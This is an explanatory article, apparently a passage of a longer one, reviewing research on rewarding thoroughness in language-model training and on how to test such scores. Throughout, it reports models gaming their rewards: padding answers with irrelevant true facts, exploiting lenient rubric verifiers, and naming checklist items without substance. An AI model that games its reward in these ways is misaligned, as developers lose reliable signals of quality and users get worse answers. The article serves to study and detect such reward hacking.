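The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each further claim worth less than the one before. The third adds $\mu$ if a judge prefers the answer to $y_{\text{ref}}$, the original model's answer to the same question. This term guards against answers that are accurate but irrelevant or unhelpful.

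The table compares three error-free answers to the question about descaling a kettle. The short one makes 4 claims, and the long one makes 20, all relevant. The padded one makes the same 4 claims as the short one and adds 36 true facts about the history of vinegar. The long answer is the only one the judge prefers to the original model's answer. The columns show the reward under different weights.

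| Answer | $F$ and $T$ | $\lambda=0$, $\mu=0$ | $\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0$ | $\lambda=0$, $\mu=0.1$ | $\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 0.800 | 0.816 | 0.800 | 0.961 |
| Long | 20 | 0.952 | 0.983 | **1.052** | **1.357** |
| Padded | 40 | **0.976** | **1.013** | 0.976 | 1.347 |

Adding the judge's term moves the long answer ahead of the padded one, but under the last set of weights, four more facts about vinegar would put the padded answer ahead again. The term also doesn't stop padding in an answer that already beats the original model's. If the long answer gained 20 facts about vinegar and the judge still ranked it above the original model's, its reward with $\lambda=0$ and $\mu=0.1$ would rise from 1.052 to 1.076.

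The padded answer wins even at $\lambda=0$ because the first term also favours more claims. Adding a claim that has probability $p$ of being supported raises the expected value of this term whenever

$$p > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

If an answer has 24 supported claims out of 46, adding any claim with more than a 0.51 chance of being supported raises the score, whether or not the claim answers the question. The safest additions are general statements that are almost certainly true.

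### True but beside the point

Chen and colleagues saw this happen in an early experiment when they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, with different versions of the reward. Earlier fact-checking software took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning, so they built a version that takes less than five seconds. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

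| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | **74.5%** | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | **54.4%** |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
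| All three ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0% | **44.2** | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second reward does better than the first on precision and claim count, but it has the lowest win rate in the table. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found that the model had added general statements with little relevance to the question. The judge's term largely solved this, but the problem returned when detail was given a higher weight. Their main model therefore uses precision and the judge but no separate reward for detail.

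As expected from the formula, the feared shift towards short answers did not occur in these runs. It did occur in a preparatory stage, where the researchers trained the model to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers, without rewarding detail. The average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

The win rate is the only figure in the table that reflects relevance, and it comes from a language model that may have a length bias. Chen and colleagues used a weaker judge for training than for evaluation, so the gain does not depend on one judge's preferences. They acknowledge that the trained model may still have adapted to quirks of the fact-checker, and that no humans checked the answers.

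### A smaller run and a mixed record

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods for making language models more factual, including this one. The table compares their results with the published ones on two of the question sets.

| Measure | Published result | Smaller reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| Precision, general questions | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
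| Supported claims, biographies | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| Supported claims, general questions | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

In the reproduction, precision rose roughly a tenth as much as in the original, and the number of supported claims fell instead of rising. But the reproduction ran for only 400 training steps, 11% of the original number, and trained only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. As Amatya and colleagues point out, a run with a tenth of the training budget does not test the method itself.

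Results in *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the benefit depends on the starting model. The paper used a VeriScore reward as a baseline for its method. This reward raised the average combined score for precision and recall from 61.5 to 68.0 with Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 with Qwen3-14B, but lowered it slightly with two smaller Qwen models. The score caps recall at 1 once an answer reaches $K$ supported claims, which limits the benefit of padding. With $K=20$, the long kettle answer and the padded one would both get full marks.

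Amatya and colleagues also looked for filler, meaning claims that the evidence supports but that do not address the question. They found that the reward of Chen and colleagues rose with the number of filler claims in a biography. After training with that reward, 36% of the model's biographies contained filler. This share was no worse than those of other methods that produced long answers, which ranged up to 46%, so the short training run does not show that the reward made the model write more filler.

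An obvious remedy is to discard irrelevant claims before counting. When Amatya and colleagues did this during evaluation, the precision of methods that wrote at length fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions. They checked the filter against their own labels for 300 claims. Where the two annotators agreed, the filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. A reward that used this filter would therefore also discourage some relevant detail, and a model might learn to name the subject in every sentence to make filler look relevant. Amatya and colleagues treat the measured drops in precision as an upper bound and leave rewards that credit only relevant claims to future work.

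The fact-checker was also too strict. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted, but only 65% of those it rejected. A true claim scores the same as a false one if the search finds no support for it. A model could therefore raise its reward by leaving out obscure facts and repeating well-documented ones, even when a thorough answer needs the obscure facts.

### Rubrics that mostly list what to include

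A rubric can penalise omissions. If one item requires the answer to mention rinsing the kettle, no number of facts about vinegar will satisfy it. For a rubric with weights $w_k$, where negative weights mark things to avoid, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

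Here $g_k$ is 1 if a verifier, usually a language model, decides that item $k$ holds for the answer, and 0 otherwise.

The verifier can misjudge an item, and the rubric can omit something important. Mahmoud and colleagues studied these problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, then had a panel of three stronger models apply the same rubrics to its answers.

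With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. Among items that the verifier had newly credited since the previous check, the share that all three panel members rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

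The mistakes fell into three types of similar size:

- **Partial credit for compound items (36%).** The item requires boiling the vinegar solution and leaving it for an hour, and the verifier accepts an answer that mentions only boiling.
- **Credit for something implied (35%).** The answer never tells the reader to rinse the kettle, but the verifier infers it from a remark about the taste of vinegar.
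- **Credit for a loose match (29%).** The item asks for the ratio of vinegar to water, and the verifier accepts any discussion of vinegar.

The kettle examples are invented, but the percentages come from over 53,000 mistakes. The mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both verifiers, although the weaker one made about seven times as many.

Better verification did not solve the second problem. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, the panel preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. A length bias would tend to favour the trained model's longer answers, so it can't explain the panel's preference for the original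 model's answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics' content is responsible. They classified 12,956 items from 500 rubrics by whether each item rewards an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, or requires it to avoid errors and other faults.

| Type of item | Share of rubric weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of something | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
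| Absence of faults | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

With these weights, the gain on the first type adds about 13 points out of 100 to the average score. Even if the model had failed every item on what to avoid, it would have lost only about 4 points. A designer can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it might mislead or ramble.

Answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims as training went on. But these findings are correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics to see whether quality recovered. They also ran each configuration only once.

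The researchers propose a warning signal that requires no panel. They give the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the model can't see the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric, and it stops shrinking around when the panel's scores peak. A developer could stop training at that point. But the signal tracks how well answers satisfy the rubric, so a developer couldn't use it to detect something the rubric had left out.

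### What naming an item earns

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces the problem to adding up item scores. In a weighted sum, points from an easy item can make up for missing a difficult one. A reminder to drink water may earn as many points as the decision to send a patient to hospital, but a language model can produce the reminder very easily.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed checklists written for each question, the kind of measure that training optimises. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about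 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in the text.

To see what the reward encourages, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and scored them again. Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by about 1 point out of 100, a rough measure of the noise. Naming a specific checklist item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9. An answer could therefore score higher after losing its main advice if it also named a checklist item.

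They repeated the test in three other domains and compared the reward for naming an item with the reward for adding correct, relevant material that nobody had asked for.

| Domain | Reward for unrequested substance | Reward for naming, as a share of this | Change in appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +22.7 | 32% | −28.9 |
| Dialogue | +17.9 | 13% | −7.1 |
| Writing | +18.9 | Not detectable | +16.0 |
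| Science | +10.8 | Not detectable | −11.2 |

A bare mention can satisfy many of the items in medicine, which had the largest loss. A science item might require the answer to derive a threshold energy from a conservation law, which takes more than naming the law. Naming left the science reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. Appropriateness in science still fell, because the model could earn points with real but unrequested material, which made its answers more redundant.

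The writing results don't fit this explanation. The writing rubrics also rewarded unrequested substance, yet appropriateness improved. The researchers suggest that the writing model may integrate additional material instead of appending it, but they leave the question open. The evidence of harm is also less secure in science than in medicine, because of two judges working without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model's science answers in 90% of comparisons and the other in 1%.

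### Items that must hold together

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five groups before training begins. In medicine, the groups follow the phases of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, deciding on tests and deciding what the patient should do next. A group earns credit only if the answer satisfies all of its items:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

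Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with item $i$, $I_k$ is the set of items in group $k$, and $\tilde w_k$ is their total weight. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. A clause might apply if the answer delays urgent care.

The table uses a rubric for the kettle question with six items of equal weight. Three concern the instructions (quantities, waiting time and rinsing), and three concern the background (what limescale is, where it comes from and why vinegar removes it). The first answer gives complete instructions. The second gives the full background but only the quantities from the instructions. The last column applies a failure clause, which cancels the credit for background that replaces usable instructions.

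| Answer | Weighted sum | Groups | Groups with failure clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.50 | **0.50** | **0.50** |
| Background and quantities | **0.67** | **0.50** | 0 |

Grouping removes the credit for mentioning the quantities without the other steps. The two answers then tie, because the full background still makes up for the missing instructions. The useful answer scores higher only with the failure clause.

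In medicine, ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8, as the next table shows. The other rows come from tests of what caused the improvement.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | **54.1** |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Original items, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Original items, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
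| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric | **35.0** | 36.8 |

Making the answers 42% shorter hardly helped. Grouping the items without changing their wording did help, so the way a designer combines items matters, as the researchers argue. But grouping recovered only about a third of the loss, so the rubrics may also omit important faults, which is the explanation Mahmoud and colleagues favour. Having a judge read the whole checklist and give one overall score worked about as well in medicine as the more elaborate ProRubric. In science, only ProRubric recovered much of the loss.

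A model can still exploit ProRubric by completing more groups than the question calls for. The trained model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. The researchers acknowledge that ProRubric reduces the problem without removing it, because the reward is still a sum across groups. Their editing test shows the same weakness on a smaller scale, since naming an item still added 2.2 points to ProRubric's reward and deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 2.2.

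The verifier is another weak point, because ProRubric turns every group into a compound item that gets a single verdict. Mahmoud and colleagues found that partial credit for compound items was the most common kind of verifier error. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* addresses this only indirectly, by evaluating the models with judges other than the one used in training. Those judges gave nearly the same ranking.

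The untrained model is also a poor standard for thoroughness. It scores well on appropriateness partly because its cautious answers leave most checklist items unmet. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions where breadth is part of the goal, the weighted sum scored slightly higher than ProRubric (62.9 against 61.1). A designer therefore has to decide which omissions matter enough to cancel the credit for everything else in a group.

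### Penalties written during training

All of these rewards stay the same while the model changes. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, add new penalties as the model finds new ways to score highly. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their rewards and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can then add one penalty to a list. A second language model checks every new answer against the list, and the reward becomes

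$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in B_t} h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $B_t$ is the list at step $t$, and $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows habit $j$. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5. A penalty leaves the list when no sampled answer triggers it any more.

They tested the method, called Dynalize, on counselling conversations and short stories. The scores come from separate benchmarks, which use different scales.

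| Task | Reward model only, best → end | With penalties, best → end |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 → 3.39 | **3.92 → 3.84** |
| Stories | 58.9 → 56.0 | **62.1 → 60.8** |

When training used the reward model alone, its score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. About 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Penalties reduced the decline and raised the best score. The test used reward models trained on people's preferences, not rubrics or claim counts, so it does not show that penalties would work for a thoroughness reward. A penalty for that kind of reward might target answers that list technical terms without using them.

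A model can avoid a penalty by changing a habit just enough that it no longer fits the penalty's description, for instance by opening with "Alright" instead of "Okay". It can also keep the habit if the habit raises the reward model's score by more than the penalty subtracts. Baldo and colleagues found that the most common habits persisted at low rates until the end of training.

Baldo and colleagues handle new ways of gaming the reward by continuing to look for them. They also tried repairing the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs of answers that demonstrated the habits they had found. Training against the repaired model again raised reward while quality fell, but the habits were mostly different. They concede that their method cannot act before a habit appears in the model's answers. Training can therefore reinforce a new habit for a while before it is penalized, and it will go unpenalized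 if the language model that writes the penalties misclassifies it as thoroughness.

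## Testing a thoroughness score before rewarding it

A developer can test a thoroughness score by scoring a long report before and after edits that have a known effect on its thoroughness. The score should fall after the developer removes the only passage that answers a question, and it shouldn't rise after they repeat a paragraph. This test takes much less compute than training a model and finding out afterwards what the reward encouraged.

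### Six checks

1. Score the same reports twice without changing them. The differences show how much the score varies by itself, which is the baseline for every other check.
2. Delete all the passages that answer one question. The score for that question should drop, and the scores for unrelated questions should stay about the same.
3. Add true but irrelevant text, for example from a report on another subject. The score should not rise.
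4. Repeat some of the report's own paragraphs. The score should not rise here either.
5. Compare reports that are about equally long but cover different amounts. The one that covers more should score higher. A developer can create such a pair by deleting an answer and filling the gap with irrelevant text.
6. Optimise lightly against the score, then have independent judges read the results.

In this invented example, a 2,000-word report advises a school on whether to replace its oil boiler with a heat pump. A rubric lists ten things to cover, worth 10 points each, and the report earns 80. The adjusted score is the rubric score minus 6 points for every 100 words above 2,000, or plus 6 for every 100 words below. Figures in bold fail a test.

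| Version of the report | Length in words | Claim count | Rubric | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,000 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Without its section on running costs | 1,600 | 48 | 60 | **84** |
| With 800 words on the school's history | **2,800** | **84** | **90** | 42 |
| With 800 words of its own text repeated | **2,800** | **84** | 80 | 32 |

A word count also falls when a section is deleted, so passing the deletion test proves little without the other checks. Both word count and claim count fail the matched-length check. If 400 words of school history replace the section on running costs, the report still has 2,000 words and 60 claims, so neither score falls even though the running costs are missing.

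The rubric fails with the school's history because the verifier wrongly accepts a remark that the Victorian boiler used to rattle as an answer to how noisy the heat pump would be. The adjusted score fails the deletion test because its penalty is too strong. Deleting the running costs removes 24 points of penalty and loses only 20 points from the rubric. With these four versions, any penalty between 1.25 and 5 points per 100 words would pass the deletion test and both padding tests.

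### RubricAtlas under deletion and padding

In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran most of these checks on a real score. They built their rubrics from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports, sorted into 99 types. For each type, language models extracted the questions that analysts repeatedly address, such as what gives an oil producer an advantage over its competitors and whether that advantage can last. Each question has several required results, each with yes-or-no checkpoints. A result scores 0 if the report being graded offers a known substitute for it, such as an industry average instead of a comparison with named competitors.

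Each question receives a score from 0 to 1, and a report's score is the weighted average of its question scores, multiplied by 100. Two language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, acted as judges.

The researchers edited 30 reports that three AI research agents had written on ten tasks. In one version of each report, they deleted every passage that answered a chosen question. In others, they made the report 40% longer by adding text from an unrelated kind of research or duplicating paragraphs. The deletion results cover 27 reports because three of the chosen questions are not in the final rubrics. The padding rows show the difference between the padded report's score and a second scoring of the unchanged text, with 95% confidence intervals.

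| Result | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the question that lost its answer | 0.64 → 0.21 | 0.57 → 0.19 |
| Questions whose score fell after losing their answer | 20 of 27 | 22 of 27 |
| Average change in questions that shared no deleted passage | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| Average change when rescoring unchanged text | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Effect of irrelevant text, in points | +1.1 (−0.9 to 3.2) | +0.8 (−1.4 to 3.0) |
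| Effect of duplicated paragraphs, in points | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.5) | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.1) |

The deletion result is convincing because deleting passages lowered scores mainly on the questions those passages helped answer. If the score merely tracked length, it would have fallen on every question, but scores on questions that used none of the deleted passages changed about as little as they did when the report was not edited. In a few cases, the affected question's score did not fall, perhaps because it had little credit to lose or because the judge found part of the answer elsewhere.

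Rescoring the unchanged reports was essential. DeepSeek's scores for them fell by 2.5 points the second time, perhaps partly because the researchers had shortened some of the instructions. Irrelevant text seemed to lower a report's score by 1.4 points when compared with the original scores, but to raise it by 1.1 points when compared with the new ones.

Neither kind of padding had a detectable net effect. But Wang and colleagues state that with 30 reports, they can exclude only effects above about 3 points. This leaves room for a length bias that would matter. Among all the agents' reports, DeepSeek's scores rose by 9.2 points for each unit of the logarithm of length. For a report that is 40% longer, this implies

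$$9.2 \times \ln(1.4) = 3.1 \text{ points}$$

which is just inside the confidence interval for irrelevant text. The test therefore can't show whether longer reports scored higher because they covered more or because they were longer. A sample of about 120 reports would roughly halve the intervals. For a score meant as a reward, the extra reports would be worth the cost, since training can turn a slight preference for padding into a habit.

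Comparing reports of similar length also left the question open. Claude-Opus-5.5 wrote the longest reports and had the highest average score under both judges. The researchers then compared only reports on the same task whose lengths were within 20% of each other. With DeepSeek as the judge, Claude won 52% of its comparisons, while GLM-5.3 won 60%. A regression that controlled for length still put Claude first. The two methods use the data differently, and the order among the leading agents remains uncertain.

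The researchers acknowledge that they did not test padding that stays on topic but adds nothing. A model in training is more likely to produce this kind of padding than to paste in text from another field. Their score also does not measure whether the content is correct. They tried to check the reports' arguments separately, using ten general rules on problems such as overstated conclusions, but the two judges rarely flagged the same problems. The judges' agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, had a median of 0.16 across the ten rules, compared with 0.71 for the checkpoints.

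### Smaller losses and false facts

In a test with 120 reports, *Super Research* (2026) made smaller changes than removing a whole answer. It removed one to three key facts from a report or added one to three relevant ones. When a language model judged the reports directly, its score moved in the right direction in only 14.8% to 22.2% of cases. A score that always moved at random would be right half the time, so the model's score must often have stayed the same. A second method, which compares a report with a graph of the relevant facts and how they connect, was right in 57.4% to 79.6% of cases.

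In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made better, worse and equivalent versions of 40 research reports, and human reviewers confirmed the direction of each change. The table shows how often each of four scoring methods identified that direction.

| Scoring method | Better versions | Worse versions | Equivalent versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompareDR, which combines separate scores with direct comparisons | **80.0%** | 47.5% | 66.7% |
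| The same criteria, with each report scored separately | 15.0% | 35.0% | **74.4%** |
| RACE, which scores a report against a reference report | 30.0% | **50.0%** | 43.6% |
| The scoring methods of the benchmarks that supplied the tasks | 52.5% | 40.0% | 15.4% |

No method recognised more than half of the worse versions. Even these figures somewhat overstate how well the methods performed, because the researchers used the same revisions to choose how large a change in score had to be to count for each method. Only two of the revisions targeted responsiveness, the category that includes coverage, so the test is better evidence about readability and reasoning than about thoroughness.

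CompareDR's method had agreed with people on 86% of 80 pairs of reports by different systems. Such agreement, a common reason for trusting a score, did not ensure that the score would fall when a report got worse. This matters for rewards because reinforcement learning compares several attempts by one model, which are usually more alike than reports by competing companies.

A deletion test also can't show whether a score rewards false statements. To test this, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors, such as a wrong date or a missing "not". With rubrics that a language model wrote from the question alone, the original scored higher than the corrupted version in 86.8% of pairs. With rubrics tied to specific evidence, it scored higher in 93.9%, which reduced the number of missed corruptions from 99 to 46.

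Another useful edit is to reword the text without changing its content, which should leave the score unchanged. *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026) reworded the abstracts of scientific papers and found that language models acting as reviewers were sensitive to the changes. In a check of six cases, people judged the original and reworded abstracts to have the same core content in 88.9% of responses.

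### Why a score can pass and still fail in training

Suppose the school's consultants lower the penalty in the adjusted score from 6 points to 2. The original still scores 80, the version without running costs scores 68, and the two padded versions score 74 and 64. The score now passes the deletion and padding tests.

A model trained on this score could still replace the 400-word section on running costs with 40 words that mention electricity prices and efficiency but never work out what the school would pay. If the verifier accepts this for both of the section's rubric items, the rubric score stays at 80 and the adjusted score rises to 87.2 because the report is 360 words shorter. The deletion test did not reveal this weakness because it removed the mention together with the analysis.

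Passing the edit tests rules out some bad scores but doesn't establish that a score is good enough to reward. In those tests, an editor makes a handful of changes to texts that an earlier model wrote. Training tries many thousands of variations and reinforces whichever score highest, so it can produce texts unlike any in the tests. This is also why Lamparth and colleagues could construct cases in which the same test results were followed by quite different outcomes.

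Light optimisation tests the score on texts that the score itself helped to select:

1. Choose questions that nobody used when designing the score, and have the model write 16 reports on each.
2. Keep the report with the highest score and another chosen at random.
3. Ask independent judges which of the two is more thorough, and separately which is more accurate and relevant. Don't show them the score or the rubric.
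4. If they clearly prefer the high scorers, train the model briefly on the score, save copies of it along the way, and repeat the comparison with reports from each copy.
5. Repeat the deletion and padding tests on the last copy's reports.

Selecting from 16 reports takes little compute, but it can only find weaknesses in the score that the untrained model's reports already exploit. During a short training run, the model can develop new habits. If the score keeps rising from one saved copy of the model to the next while the judges stop preferring the results, the developer has caught the gaming early and still has a copy from before it began. But a good result after 100 steps does not guarantee one after 10,000, so the comparisons need to continue during the full run.

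Withholding the rubric matters because a judge who sees it may repeat its omissions. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training run, the panel's preference reversed when it no longer used the rubric. The judges also need testing. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with experts on texts that averaged about 9,250 tokens. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 matched the experts' preferences on three of the tasks.

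| Task | No guidance | With a rubric | With a rubric and reference material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports in Chinese | 47% | **71%** | 70% |
| Structure of scientific surveys | 42% | **72%** | 15% |
| Content of scientific surveys | **33%** | 20% | 20% |

A rubric made the same judge much better at one task and worse at another, so results on one kind of text are a poor guide to results on another. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which checks a benchmark of long scientific answers against human preferences, advises evaluators to pay closer attention to annotators' expertise. It also distinguishes accuracy in ranking whole systems from accuracy on individual answers. A reward depends on accuracy on individual answers, because errors that cancel out in a system's average still affect which answers training reinforces.

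### What readers learned

Expert ratings of a report are still opinions, so a more direct test is whether people who read it can then answer questions or make a decision. This is the closest equivalent to the holdout experiments platforms use to look for long-run value.

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, tested short summaries of medical research on 150 people without medical training. For each of 50 scientific abstracts that already had a human-written plain-language summary, a language model wrote six more. Participants rated the summaries and answered multiple-choice questions, which were the same for every version.

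None of the machine-written summaries got higher ratings than the human-written ones, but on most qualities there was no significant difference. Standard readability formulas even scored the machine-written ones as easier to read. But participants answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human-written summaries, which a developer relying on ratings or readability would have missed.

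The researchers also checked whether ten automated metrics predicted how many questions a participant would get right. Only one was a statistically significant predictor, and that metric is itself based on answering questions. Participants' own ratings did predict their comprehension, so the ratings carried some information about learning even though they did not reflect the gap between human and machine writing. The summaries were short, and the machine-written ones were longer than the human-written ones. Readers of a report of several thousand words might also skim or give up, which could widen the difference between approval and learning.

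Some tests of reports use a language model as the reader. In *Super Research*, the model answers exam questions using only what the report contains. Among 12 research systems, Gemini Deep Research had the best coverage score (33.2, compared with 28.3 for Sonar Deep Research), but Sonar did best on the exam (26.5, compared with 23.0 for Gemini). *COMPREHEND* (2026) tests whether a report is useful for a task. GPT-5.4 Mini writes a report of about 1,000 words on a chatbot's strengths and weaknesses, then uses it to predict the chatbot's scores on 64 prompts.

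A language model can check whether a report contains the information, but not whether a person with limited time and patience would find it. If the heat pump report put its running costs after 800 words of school history, a model would probably still find them, while a busy head teacher might not. If the test used human readers with a fixed time limit, padding would lower a report's score, just as it makes the report less useful in practice.

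The questions also determine what counts as learning. For *ReLay* (2026), a study of personalised medical summaries, three medical annotators each picked the best comprehension questions from a set that GPT-4o had written. On a shared sample, the questions they had in common made up only 41% of all the questions that any of them had picked. If a developer rewarded exam results, a model could learn to cover whatever examiners tend to ask and leave out the rest. Changing the questions regularly and keeping them out of training would make this harder. Human reader tests are too slow to score millions of reports, so their main use is to check periodically whether a faster score still correlates with what people learn.
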